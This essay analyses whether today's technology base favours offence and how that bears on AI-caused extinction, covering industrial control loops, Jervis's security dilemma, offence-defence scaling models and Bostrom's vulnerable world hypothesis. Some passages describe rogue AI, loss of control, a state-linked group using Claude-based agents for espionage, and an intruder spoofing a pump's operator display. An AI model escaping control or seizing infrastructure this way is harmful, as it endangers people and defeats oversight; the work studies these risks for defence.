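# Offence-dominant technology and the risk of human extinction from AI

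## Background: machines run by software, and what extinction would mean

A technology base is all the tools, machines, infrastructure and know-how that someone could use at a given time, whoever owns them. Today's includes power stations, waterworks, ports, cars, laboratories, data centres and millions of robots, along with the skills to run them. A technology base favours offence when causing a given harm takes far fewer resources than preventing it. Some researchers worry that today's technology base favours offence, and that a hostile artificial intelligence (AI), or people using a powerful one, could exploit this to kill a very large number of people, perhaps everyone.

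Existing technology sets an attacker's starting point. An attacker who has to build weapons needs factories, materials and time, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice. Taking over machines that are already in the right places mainly requires access to them. A utility's pumps are therefore part of its enemies' technology base too, if those enemies can get at the controls. A technology base also includes things defenders would use, such as hospitals, hand tools, food stores and valves that a person can turn, so a large one is not automatically dangerous.

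### How a computer controls a physical process

A pump lifts water from a well into a town's storage tank. A sensor in the tank measures the water's depth and sends the figure to a controller, a small computer in the pump house. The controller compares the figure with a set point, the depth the operators want, say four metres. If the water is lower, the controller signals an actuator, the part that does the physical work, which here is the pump's motor or a valve on the pipe. The sensor sends new figures as the water rises, and at four metres the controller switches the motor off. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the United States' standards institute, calls this circuit a control loop. A large plant has many such loops, and some supply the set points for others. A system in which computers sense and control physical processes is called a cyber-physical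 system.

The same job once needed no computer. A float on the water could open and close an electrical switch, and anyone who wanted a different depth had to go and move the float. Factories similarly used racks of relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), and changing what a machine did meant rewiring the racks. In 1968 the transmission division of General Motors asked for an electronic replacement. The engineers who won the contract built the first programmable logic controller, a rugged computer whose behaviour a technician changes by loading new code. It was designed to be easy to change, but this also means that someone other than the owner can change what the machine does if they can load code onto it.

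Software is the set of instructions that a computer carries out. The computer stores them as data, so replacing them requires no new parts. Firmware is software that is stored in a device's permanent memory and runs its basic functions, such as starting up, reading a sensor or driving a motor. Most owners never see it. An update replaces some or all of a device's software. A technician can load it through a cable, or a manufacturer can send it over a network to large numbers of devices at once. A reprogrammable device is any machine or controller that accepts such updates.

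An intruder who gained access to the pump's controller could raise the set point until the tank overflowed, or load a program that started and stopped the motor until it burned out. The intruder could also make the operators' screen show a steady level of four metres while the tank drained. NIST lists incidents that such systems may face, including changed commands, altered software, false information sent to operators, and interference with the safety equipment that should catch the first three.

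But code cannot give the pump abilities that its parts lack. The motor has a top speed, an overflow pipe works by gravity, and the pump cannot leave the pump house. How much harm a seized machine can do depends on what it could already do and what is near it, so an intruder could do more harm with a car or a pump that doses a chemical than with a well pump. People can also take control from the computer. NIST describes a manual mode in which humans control the process completely, and it recommends designing plants so that they can fall back to it. It also recommends leaving the physical key on a programmable controller in the "Run" position except while someone is programming it, which costs almost nothing but depends on people remembering to do it.

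Few utilities keep a worker at every pump. A control centre collects readings from distant sites, every few seconds or every minute, and can send back new set points. Older control systems were isolated from other networks and used their own specialised hardware and protocols. According to NIST, operators have since adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols, which let them work on the machines remotely but leave the machines much less isolated. Cyber-physical systems now run in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, including dams, chemicals, food and health care. These sectors also depend on one another. NIST describes a case in which a power grid's control system loses its microwave link. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, the imbalance causes a wide blackout, and water treatment stops because it has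 no electricity. The town's pump could fail in this way even if nobody had interfered with its controller.

Many of these machines run old code. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed, and it is usually fixed with an update called a patch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, says that infrastructure software may go without patches for years and sometimes decades. This is partly because the machines have long service lives and often have to run without a break, and because NIST advises testing every patch under field conditions before installing it. Testing matters more here than on an office computer, because a faulty update to a water system may cut off the water.

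*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) answers the objection that AI is "just software" by arguing that software already acts through physical infrastructure, so a model's effect depends on the decisions it informs and the actions it enables. A model with no outside tools can still do damage if a person follows its bad advice. If the same model is connected to a control centre, it can act directly, within its permissions. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of security problems in AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through tools with little supervision), cites Agents4PLC, a project in which agents write and check programs for industrial controllers. A logical error in such a program could make a machine overheat or break, even without an attacker. The survey also cites AutoRT, which uses large models to direct fleets of robots.

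### Four different outcomes

People who warn about AI often don't distinguish between very different outcomes. The most familiar is a disaster that kills many people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions, but governments, farms and trade carried on, and survivors still had working institutions to help them recover. Poisoned water in a dozen cities would be a smaller disaster of this kind.

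Civilisation would collapse if the large systems that feed, power and govern people stopped working over most of the world and did not soon return. Billions could die, because most people depend on food and fuel that others bring to them. Unlike extinction, collapse would leave survivors who might rebuild, though how likely they would be to succeed is uncertain.

Humans could permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that draws on experts from more than thirty countries and international organisations, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The loss is permanent if regaining control is impossible. People might live on, in comfort or in misery, but be unable to change the world's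 direction. According to the report, experts disagree sharply about these risks. Some think that such a loss could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Others find these outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Extinction means the death of every human being, which is far harder to bring about than it sounds. If a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of the world's roughly eight billion people, about eight million would still be alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, concluded that extinction would not be easy to cause.

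Much of the literature uses looser terms than "extinction". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans. In one of its scenarios, automated drone forces escalate a border conflict into a world war that kills almost everybody. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, and most people die within months. Both scenarios count as omnicide, but neither, as described, ends in extinction. An argument that they would lead to extinction must also explain how the survivors die.

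One outcome can lead to another. Critch and Tsimerman also describe an extinction that nobody intends. Robots gain legal rights, become the main producers and consumers, and outnumber human voters. Solar panels then replace crops because they earn more, and most of the remaining people starve. Humans in that story lose control years before they die in large numbers. The story is fiction with dates attached, useful for showing an order of events but not evidence that the events are likely. Each step from one outcome to the next needs its own support, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes evidence for a single mechanism from evidence for a complete path to extinction. For example, showing that an intruder can seize a water pump is good evidence that a local disaster is possible, but weak evidence about the survival of the species.

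### Two kinds of attacker

Some attackers would be states, organised groups or individuals using AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, distinguishes two ways AI might help them carry out a cyberattack. With "uplift", the AI works as a collaborator, so that people of modest skill can attempt attacks that once required experts. With "autonomy", the AI carries out the whole attack, from reconnaissance to the final objective. Because a person chose that objective, even a fully automated attack of this kind is not the work of a rogue AI.

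In at least one reported case, described in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a group that was most likely sponsored by the Chinese state used agents built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for cyber-espionage. The group aimed to obtain information, which is very different from wrecking machinery. People might also hijack someone else's agents, and the victim could easily mistake such an attack for an AI acting on its own.

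A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and that they can no longer control. Such goals can arise without malice or any human-like motive. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a computer game. During training the coin was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved it, the agent passed the coin and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there instead of to the coin. That error is harmless in a game. For a severe loss of control, Bengio and colleagues say that an AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Existing technology affects the danger from a rogue AI through the opportunities it provides, since an AI with access to an electricity grid has opportunities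 that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

The two kinds of attacker can overlap. Someone might instruct an AI to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free, and the attack would then begin with a person and end with a rogue AI. The distinction still matters because the attackers would differ in what they want and what could stop them. Most people who attack others hope to survive, and the threat of retaliation or prison can deter many of them. Few have wanted everyone dead. Critch and Tsimerman observe that groups have openly called for human extinction, but the one they name, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, asks people to stop having children and does not propose to kill them. A rogue AI would not need food or clean air, so human extinction might not hinder its goals. But it would need electricity, chips and repairs, which human workers provide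 for now.

### How the question arose

The question goes back to the Cold War. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the "security dilemma", in which one state arms itself for safety and frightens others into arming too. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and each side's weapons could be used for either. Later writers extended the comparison from armies to dangerous technologies in general. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. The literature on AI, meanwhile, had concentrated on intelligence itself. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* summarises Bostrom's older picture of a superintelligent machine that improves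 its own design, manipulates people and hacks into software across the world. In that picture, attacks on human-built systems are one threat among several. Several papers in 2025 and 2026 gave them more prominence. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that attackers hold the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure, and Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update might put millions of robots under an adversary's control. The forum writer otto.barten examined in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* whether AI that follows its users' intentions could hold off a hostile one.

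How much do existing machines and infrastructure add to the risk that a rogue AI, or people using AI, will kill everyone? How far could better defences lower that risk, and at what cost?

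## What it means for a technology to favour offence

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that two variables affect how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Between armies, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state are visibly different from those it would need for an attack.

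Whether an arms race dies out depends on how much it costs each side to offset its rival's new arms. Suppose it costs half of what the rival spent. If one side spends $100 million, the other spends $50 million in response, the first then spends $25 million, and soon both stop. If offsetting costs twice what the rival spent, the same $100 million leads to a response of $200 million, then $400 million, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or attacks.

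The second variable decides whether a state can protect itself without frightening anybody. If attack needs special equipment, an aggressor has to buy it first, which gives others time to prepare. Fortifications are the clearest case of purely defensive equipment because they can't cross a border. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which complicated the supply of any invading army, including a Russian one going the other way. Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

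| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look the same** | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side wants to strike first | Arming still worries the neighbours, but all can be fairly safe at once |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but preparing for it gives others warning | Peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons of attack, and aggressors reveal themselves |

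Jervis thought that in most periods defence had the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons were hard to tell apart. European governments before 1914 acted as if attack had the advantage, expecting short, decisive wars and hurrying to mobilise first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and he argued that leaders who understood the weapons they already owned would have dug in on their own territory. People can badly misjudge whether the weapons of their time favour attack or defence, and act on the mistake.

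Long before Jervis wrote, diplomats had objected to his second variable, whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German breakthrough of 1940, but a well-placed French reserve of tanks could have cut it off. Anti-aircraft missiles can be used only when enemy planes come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis conceded that many weapons are hard to classify but thought the extremes were clear enough. A state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army threatens nobody, while heavy mobile artillery is most useful to a state that plans to break through forts.

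It is harder to infer a buyer's intentions from ordinary machines than from tanks. A delivery robot or a chemical pump looks the same whether or not the buyer intends to misuse it, so the purchase doesn't warn anyone.

### Putting a number on the advantage

Jervis separated two questions about whether offence has the advantage. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. The first answer mostly affects arms races, and the second affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

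Closer study of the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 left Jervis unwilling to draw any firm conclusion about the first question. The war had at first seemed to favour defence, because missiles costing $20,000 destroyed tanks costing half a million. But comparing the prices of single weapons leaves out the cost of the missiles that miss, the soldiers who fire them, and whatever the attacker brings to protect its tanks.

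*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker requires to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The idea extends to other harms if we divide what an attacker must spend to do a given harm by what a defender must spend to prevent it. If the attacker needs $3 million and the defender $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. If the attacker needs $1 million and the defender $50 million, the balance is 1:50 and the technology is offence-dominant for that harm. Some writers invert the ratio, so that a higher number means an easier attack.

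Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, gave definitions of this kind a common form. They write F(A, D) for the success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. Success could be the area of land captured, the number of computers disabled, or a yes or no. Investment could be dollars, armoured divisions, or whatever each side gives up by fighting. This function yields two measures. The first is the ratio between a given D and the smallest A that achieves a fixed level of success against it. The second is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio, such as equal investment.

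For computer attacks, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several more meanings of "favouring offence". Some people mean how much damage an attack does, and others mean the power to coerce a rival without attacking it. A few mean the inconvenience of defending, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

Nuclear missiles show how much these measures can differ. Attack has an enormous advantage in cost, because no state can afford a defence that would save its cities, and an equally clear advantage in the extent of damage. But the attacker is very unlikely to come out of the war better off, because the victim will destroy it in return. Once each side has missiles that would survive a first blow, neither gains by striking first. Jervis therefore judged that nuclear weapons have the same effect as a strong defence. Security is fairly cheap (the United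 States was then spending less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack), and both sides can have it at the same time. His conclusion requires an attacker who fears retaliation, so it offers no reassurance about a group that wants to die or an AI that has no cities to lose.

A greater advantage for offence isn't always worse for the states involved. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has an intermediate one, because deterrence then takes large armies and the wars that still happen are large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This last result doesn't make a weapon that could kill most of a population in one attack any less worrying.

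### A castle, a missile, a pathogen and a software flaw

From the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, European fortresses grew stronger faster than the means of destroying them, according to a history that Jervis quotes. An attacker had to spend a great deal to take one. Firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century, and the same walls lost their power to resist. The castle had not changed, so the balance cannot have been a property of the castle. It belonged to castles and guns together, at a particular date. (Whether such swings are common in history, or mostly in the eye of the historian, is a separate dispute.)

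If the test is whether a technology rewards striking first, a castle is defensive in both periods, because its garrison gives up its main advantage by marching out. But a wall in one place can help an attack in another. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister looked forward to finishing the fortifications on Germany's western border, and expected the countries of Central Europe to change their foreign policies once France could not enter Germany.

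In missile defence, the number of weapons matters as much as their price. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship firing interceptors at incoming missiles. In a standard model, the ship divides its interceptors evenly among the missiles, and each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. Suppose that chance is 80 per cent and every missile that isn't intercepted hits the ship. With two interceptors per missile, each missile has a 4 per cent chance of getting through (0.2 × 0.2). If the attacker fires 25 missiles and the ship fires 50 interceptors, the attacker can expect one hit. If both sides fire ten times as many weapons, the attacker can expect ten hits. To keep the expected number of hits at one against 625 missiles, the ship would need four interceptors per missile, or 2,500 in all. Even if a missile and an interceptor cost the same, the defender would then have to spend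 four times as much as the attacker, rather than twice as much.

Whether a defender can tolerate one hit depends on the warhead. A ship may survive a conventional warhead, but a single nuclear one would effectively destroy a city. Interceptors good enough to protect whole cities would let their owner launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. This is why Jervis classed such defences as offensive, and it was one reason the superpowers agreed to limit them.

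People who work on protection against biological threats often call biology offence-dominant, according to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the blog The Course Correct. An attacker has to make an engineered pathogen only once, because infected people then produce more copies at no cost to the attacker. Defenders have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then deliver it to everyone at risk. If they start after the release, many people may die before the vaccine arrives.

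Timing can change the result, though. The essay argues that a successful pandemic would be much harder to cause in a world where everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments. Defenders would then have done much of their work before the attack, although they would have had to guess which pathogens to prepare for. The incentive to attack is a separate question. A state whose own people would catch the disease has a strong reason never to release it, however cheap it is. If that state secretly vaccinated its own population, it would lose this reason, so even a vaccine could make an attack more attractive.

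A zero day is a software flaw that neither the developer nor the users know about. An attacker who finds one can use it on every machine that runs the software. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, exploited four zero days in Windows. The defender's remedy is a patch, which also costs almost nothing to copy once somebody has written it, but each owner has to install it. The cost ratio therefore depends less on the price of the flaw or the patch than on who finds the flaw first and how quickly owners install the patch.

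Even the attacker's side of the ratio is hard to measure. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million. Many scholars argue that cyberattacks have had small and reversible effects, which would make the flaw a weak weapon even if it is a cheap one. But a flaw becomes worthless against any machine whose owner repairs it, so an attacker has a reason to use it soon. Jervis made the same point about bombers that are easy to destroy on the ground. The two sides also do much the same research, because anyone who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first, so an outsider watching a team hunt for flaws could not tell from the work alone which side it was on.

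### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

A fixed ratio such as 3:1 implies that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. The warship example breaks this rule, and Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that many other conflicts do too. A wall along a whole border achieves far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter wall. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its eastern border fortifications, along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the Germans exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence might have done considerably better.

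A model of a ground invasion shows how the balance between offence and defence can shift as two equal armies grow. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly over ten crossing points. The attacker sends as many troops as will fit to a few of them, and loses twice as many troops as the defender has at each point where it breaks through. Call the largest force that fits at one point a unit. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has only 0.1 at each point, and an attacker who sends everything to one point loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 across. If each side has two units, the attacker strikes at two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 across. If each side has five, the defender has 0.5 at every point, so the attacker loses every full unit it sends and gets no troops across.

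The second model replaces crossing points with software flaws. An attacker and a defender search the same system, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If there are ten flaws and one unit of effort finds one on average, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when both sides spend one unit. This rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw. The ratio of the effort the attacker needs to the effort the defender spends also changes. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs two units if the defender spends five, and ten if the defender spends nine. If the defender spends more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

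Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first by exploiting gaps in the defence, but the defender benefits once it can fill every gap. The pattern appears when a fully defended point is safe, when the defender can cover every point, when partial cover leaves some points exposed, and when the attacker fails overall if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. More missiles on both sides would then keep helping the attacker. Drones that can hover, coordinate and fight off several opponents in turn might fill the air around a target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

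As an illustration, a small variant of the software model gives the chance that an attacker has any way in. A system has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that this happens for none of the ten is (1 − p(1 − p))^10, so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

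| Chance that each side finds any given flaw (p) | Chance that the attacker holds at least one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

An attacker does best when both sides can find some of a system's flaws but not almost all of them. If both find few, the attacker usually has nothing to use, and if both find almost all, the defender has usually repaired the ones the attacker knows about. A tool that raises each side's chance of finding a given flaw from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes the system much less safe, while a further improvement to 0.99 makes it much safer.

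The model assumes that the two sides are equally skilled, that their discoveries are independent, and that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. Unequal skill changes the result a great deal. The attacker's chance is about 40 per cent if the defender finds 90 per cent of flaws and the attacker finds 50 per cent, but over 99 per cent if those rates are swapped. The defender can benefit when discoveries are not independent. If both sides used the same tool and it always found the same flaws, the attacker would never find one that the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that greater overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours defence.

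The third assumption is the least realistic for machines that control physical processes, because many go without patches for years. Suppose both sides find 99 per cent of flaws, but the defender repairs only half of those it finds before an attack. The attacker's chance then rises from 9 per cent to 99.9 per cent. In this case, nearly all of the benefit of better search depends on installing the repairs.

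The number of flaws also matters. In a system with 1,000 flaws, a defender who finds 99 per cent still misses about ten, and an equally skilled attacker will almost certainly know at least one of them. Large systems therefore need a far more thorough search before the defender benefits. To do harm, an attacker who knows of a flaw must still reach a machine that has it and make that machine do something destructive.

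The security researcher Eric Rescorla took a gloomier view of this problem in 2005. He argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would mean that looking for them does defenders little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this may hold while both sides search only a little. But if automated tools make searching much easier, they expect attackers to benefit first and defenders later, unless the tools lead both sides to the same flaws from the start, in which case defenders could gain sooner. Defenders' long-run gain also depends on developers not adding new flaws faster than the tools can find them. Finding out how far AI has already improved either side's ability to search would require measurements that the model does not provide.

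### The objection that there is no single balance

Critics of the theory that grew out of Jervis's article have long doubted that anyone can measure the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics had exaggerated the difficulty, but Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still began by asking whether a meaningful balance exists. Lohn thinks that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable for cyber conflict, because people care about many different outcomes.

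The Course Correct develops the objection with three invented countries, showing that the balance between the cost of attack and the cost of defence depends on the target and the aim, even when the attacker is the same. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace would have to spend to stop it, a balance of 3:1. To seize all of Nationplace, the balance is 1:1, because the small population cannot defend the whole territory. Against exposed Stateground, Countryland's attack would cost half as much as the defence, a balance of 1:2.

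The balance also changes if the two sides swap roles. Nationplace has built its forces for attack, and it could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to stop it, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives what the essay calls a compound balance of 1:2. This is below one, so both countries have some incentive to attack, although defence has the advantage in one direction.

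Countryland then builds walls. These raise the balance against Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1, and the compound balance becomes 3:1, which favours defence. But Stateground secretly owns a contagious biological weapon and has held back only because the disease might spread to its own people. The walls make that less likely, and the compound balance between Stateground and Countryland falls to 1:50. The essay averages compound balances using the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 1:4, so the walls have made the three countries less safe overall despite making one border safer.

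The figures are invented, so they show that a defensive measure could backfire but not how often one does. Walls that stop an army don't usually stop people from carrying a disease, and the essay concedes that the problem disappears if travellers still cross. The averaging is also open to question, since someone worried about a rogue AI might look only at the 1:50, reasoning that the AI could choose whichever conflict suited it best. The essay raises this possibility but doesn't settle which rule is right. It also accepts that the attacker and defender are obvious in some cases, such as a lone terrorist with a pathogen. A single direction is enough in those cases, so the compound balance isn't needed.

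The objection succeeds against claims like "cyber favours offence", but not against a claim that states an attacker, target, harm and date. For example, someone might claim that in 2026 a criminal group of ten people could cut off a particular city's water for a day for less than the utility would have to spend to prevent it. That might be false, but an investigator would know what evidence to look for. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise describe *an* offence-defence balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Their result implies that a claim should also state how much the defender is already spending.

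Changing any one of the four details can reverse the answer. Lohn's attackers range from states with large teams to thrill seekers with borrowed tools, and include insiders, who need little skill because they already have access. Targets differ as much. A large bank can pay people to watch its network all night, while water and other infrastructure systems are numerous, varied and hard to defend well. Others may pay for the target's defence, since software companies write the patches and governments share warnings, so a calculation that counts only the utility's own spending will understate the cost of defence. The date matters because code, prices and skills all change.

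The harm is the detail people most often leave out. In the invented example, Countryland's balance went from 3:1 to 1:1 when it wanted all the territory instead of half. The change can also go the other way. Cutting off a city's water for a day may be cheap compared with preventing it, while killing everyone in the city may be very expensive, because people can leave, boil river water or bring in tankers. A technology can therefore be offence-dominant for the smaller harm but not for the larger one.

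Lohn suggests asking the more modest question of which way AI is likely to shift the balance from where it stands now. This doesn't require an exact ratio, because one can often tell that a tool makes defence cheaper without knowing how much defence costs in total.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework for thinking about that shift. They treat the whole of society as the defender and ask what makes harmful or protective uses of an AI system spread. The framework has six parts:

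- raw capability, meaning the range of things the system can do and how well it does them, before any safeguards
- access and control, meaning who may use the system and in what ways
- adaptability, meaning how easily people can modify it or transfer its abilities to another system
- release and spread, meaning how the developer distributes it and how easily others can build it into their products
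- safeguards, such as refusals of harmful requests and monitoring of use
- the social and political setting, including laws and tensions between states

Corsi and colleagues apply the idea of favouring offence to disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that fools professionals, but the same knowledge can help another user spot subtle errors in such advice. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to modify, a propagandist can remove its safeguards, while a defender can adapt it to detect new tactics. The same system may therefore favour offence in one use and defence in another. Corsi and colleagues still think attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting against all of them.

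The six parts also affect one another. For example, tight access controls can limit the harm from a very capable system, but they also keep some defenders from using it. The framework has no units or weights so far and leaves measurement to future work, so two analysts could agree on every entry for a given model and still disagree about whether releasing it would help attackers more than defenders.

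## When a whole technology base favours offence

A claim about a whole technology base can specify an attacker, a harm and a date, but the attacker chooses the target and the method. Suppose a group could cause a certain disaster by any of five routes. Each would cost the group $2 million to use and the defender $1 million to close. Each route alone has a balance of 2:1, which favours defence. But the attacker needs only one open route, while the defender has to close all five, for $5 million. The balance for the whole base is therefore 1:2.5, which favours offence even though no single technology in it does.

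Defenders can spend less if one measure blocks several routes to the same harm. Stored food, for example, would help people survive either a crop disease or a long blackout. Defenders must spend more whenever someone installs a machine that opens a new route. Whether a technology base favours offence for a given harm therefore depends partly on how many separate routes lead to that harm and how much the defences against them overlap.

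### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that we haven't drawn one yet to luck, and notes that we can't un-invent a technology once we have it.

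Nick Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists would eventually discover this, and a ban on research would only delay them. Governments could try to confiscate the ingredients, but civilisation can hardly do without metal, and pieces of glass would remain for a long time. Among billions of people, hundreds might each destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

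Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every seriously illegal act. The world has no dependable way of making states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom's main remedies, far more effective policing and global governance, address the first two features.

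He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In a world of eight billion, 6.8 billion people could survive an event that meets this definition. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but he uses a lower threshold because lesser disasters could also justify drastic precautions. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

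Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| **2a** | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
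| **2b** | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one |
| **0** | A technology carries a hidden risk that responsible people trigger by accident | A physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter |

In Type 1, ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. The world would count as vulnerable if the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, because only one team would have to succeed.

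People who use AI to attack could create a Type 1 or Type 2a vulnerability, depending on whether they are a small group or a state. Bostrom also lists a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible Type 2a case, since a developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. A rogue AI is harder to classify because the default condition describes a population of actors with recognisably human motives, and the AI would be an additional actor whose motives might be nothing like theirs. Type 0 comes closest, if developers went ahead in good faith and were wrong about the danger.

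### When the dangerous machines are already installed

A new idea can turn ordinary, widespread things into a danger. In the nuclear example, glass, metal and batteries had been everywhere for decades before anyone knew what they could do together, and by then nobody could remove them. An offence-dominant technology base could work in the same way if someone developed software that could seize large numbers of the cars, pumps and controllers already in use. The urn metaphor draws attention to the next invention, but Bostrom's hypothesis also covers this case, because it refers to a set of capabilities and counts ideas and techniques as technology.

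The comparison has an important weakness, because any sheet of glass would work in Bostrom's example, whereas real machines run different software, are connected to different networks and differ greatly in the harm they can do. An attacker who has learnt to control one model of pump may have to start again with another model.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a "state of vulnerability" as one in which a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get, enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control once some catalyst occurs. The paper considers it implausible that society will avoid this state, because economic and strategic pressures encourage people to give AI systems more access. In its map of what could happen next, only a small minority of pathways avoid a loss of control for as long as the system is in service. That share isn't a probability, because some pathways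 may be much more likely than others.

Some new weapons would do their damage by making existing infrastructure fail. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous AI cyber-weapons create a credible path to catastrophe. A government would have to develop such a weapon, and others might notice the programme. But the weapon would be software, and the harm to people would come from the failure of power stations and waterworks that already exist.

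### The single-domain argument

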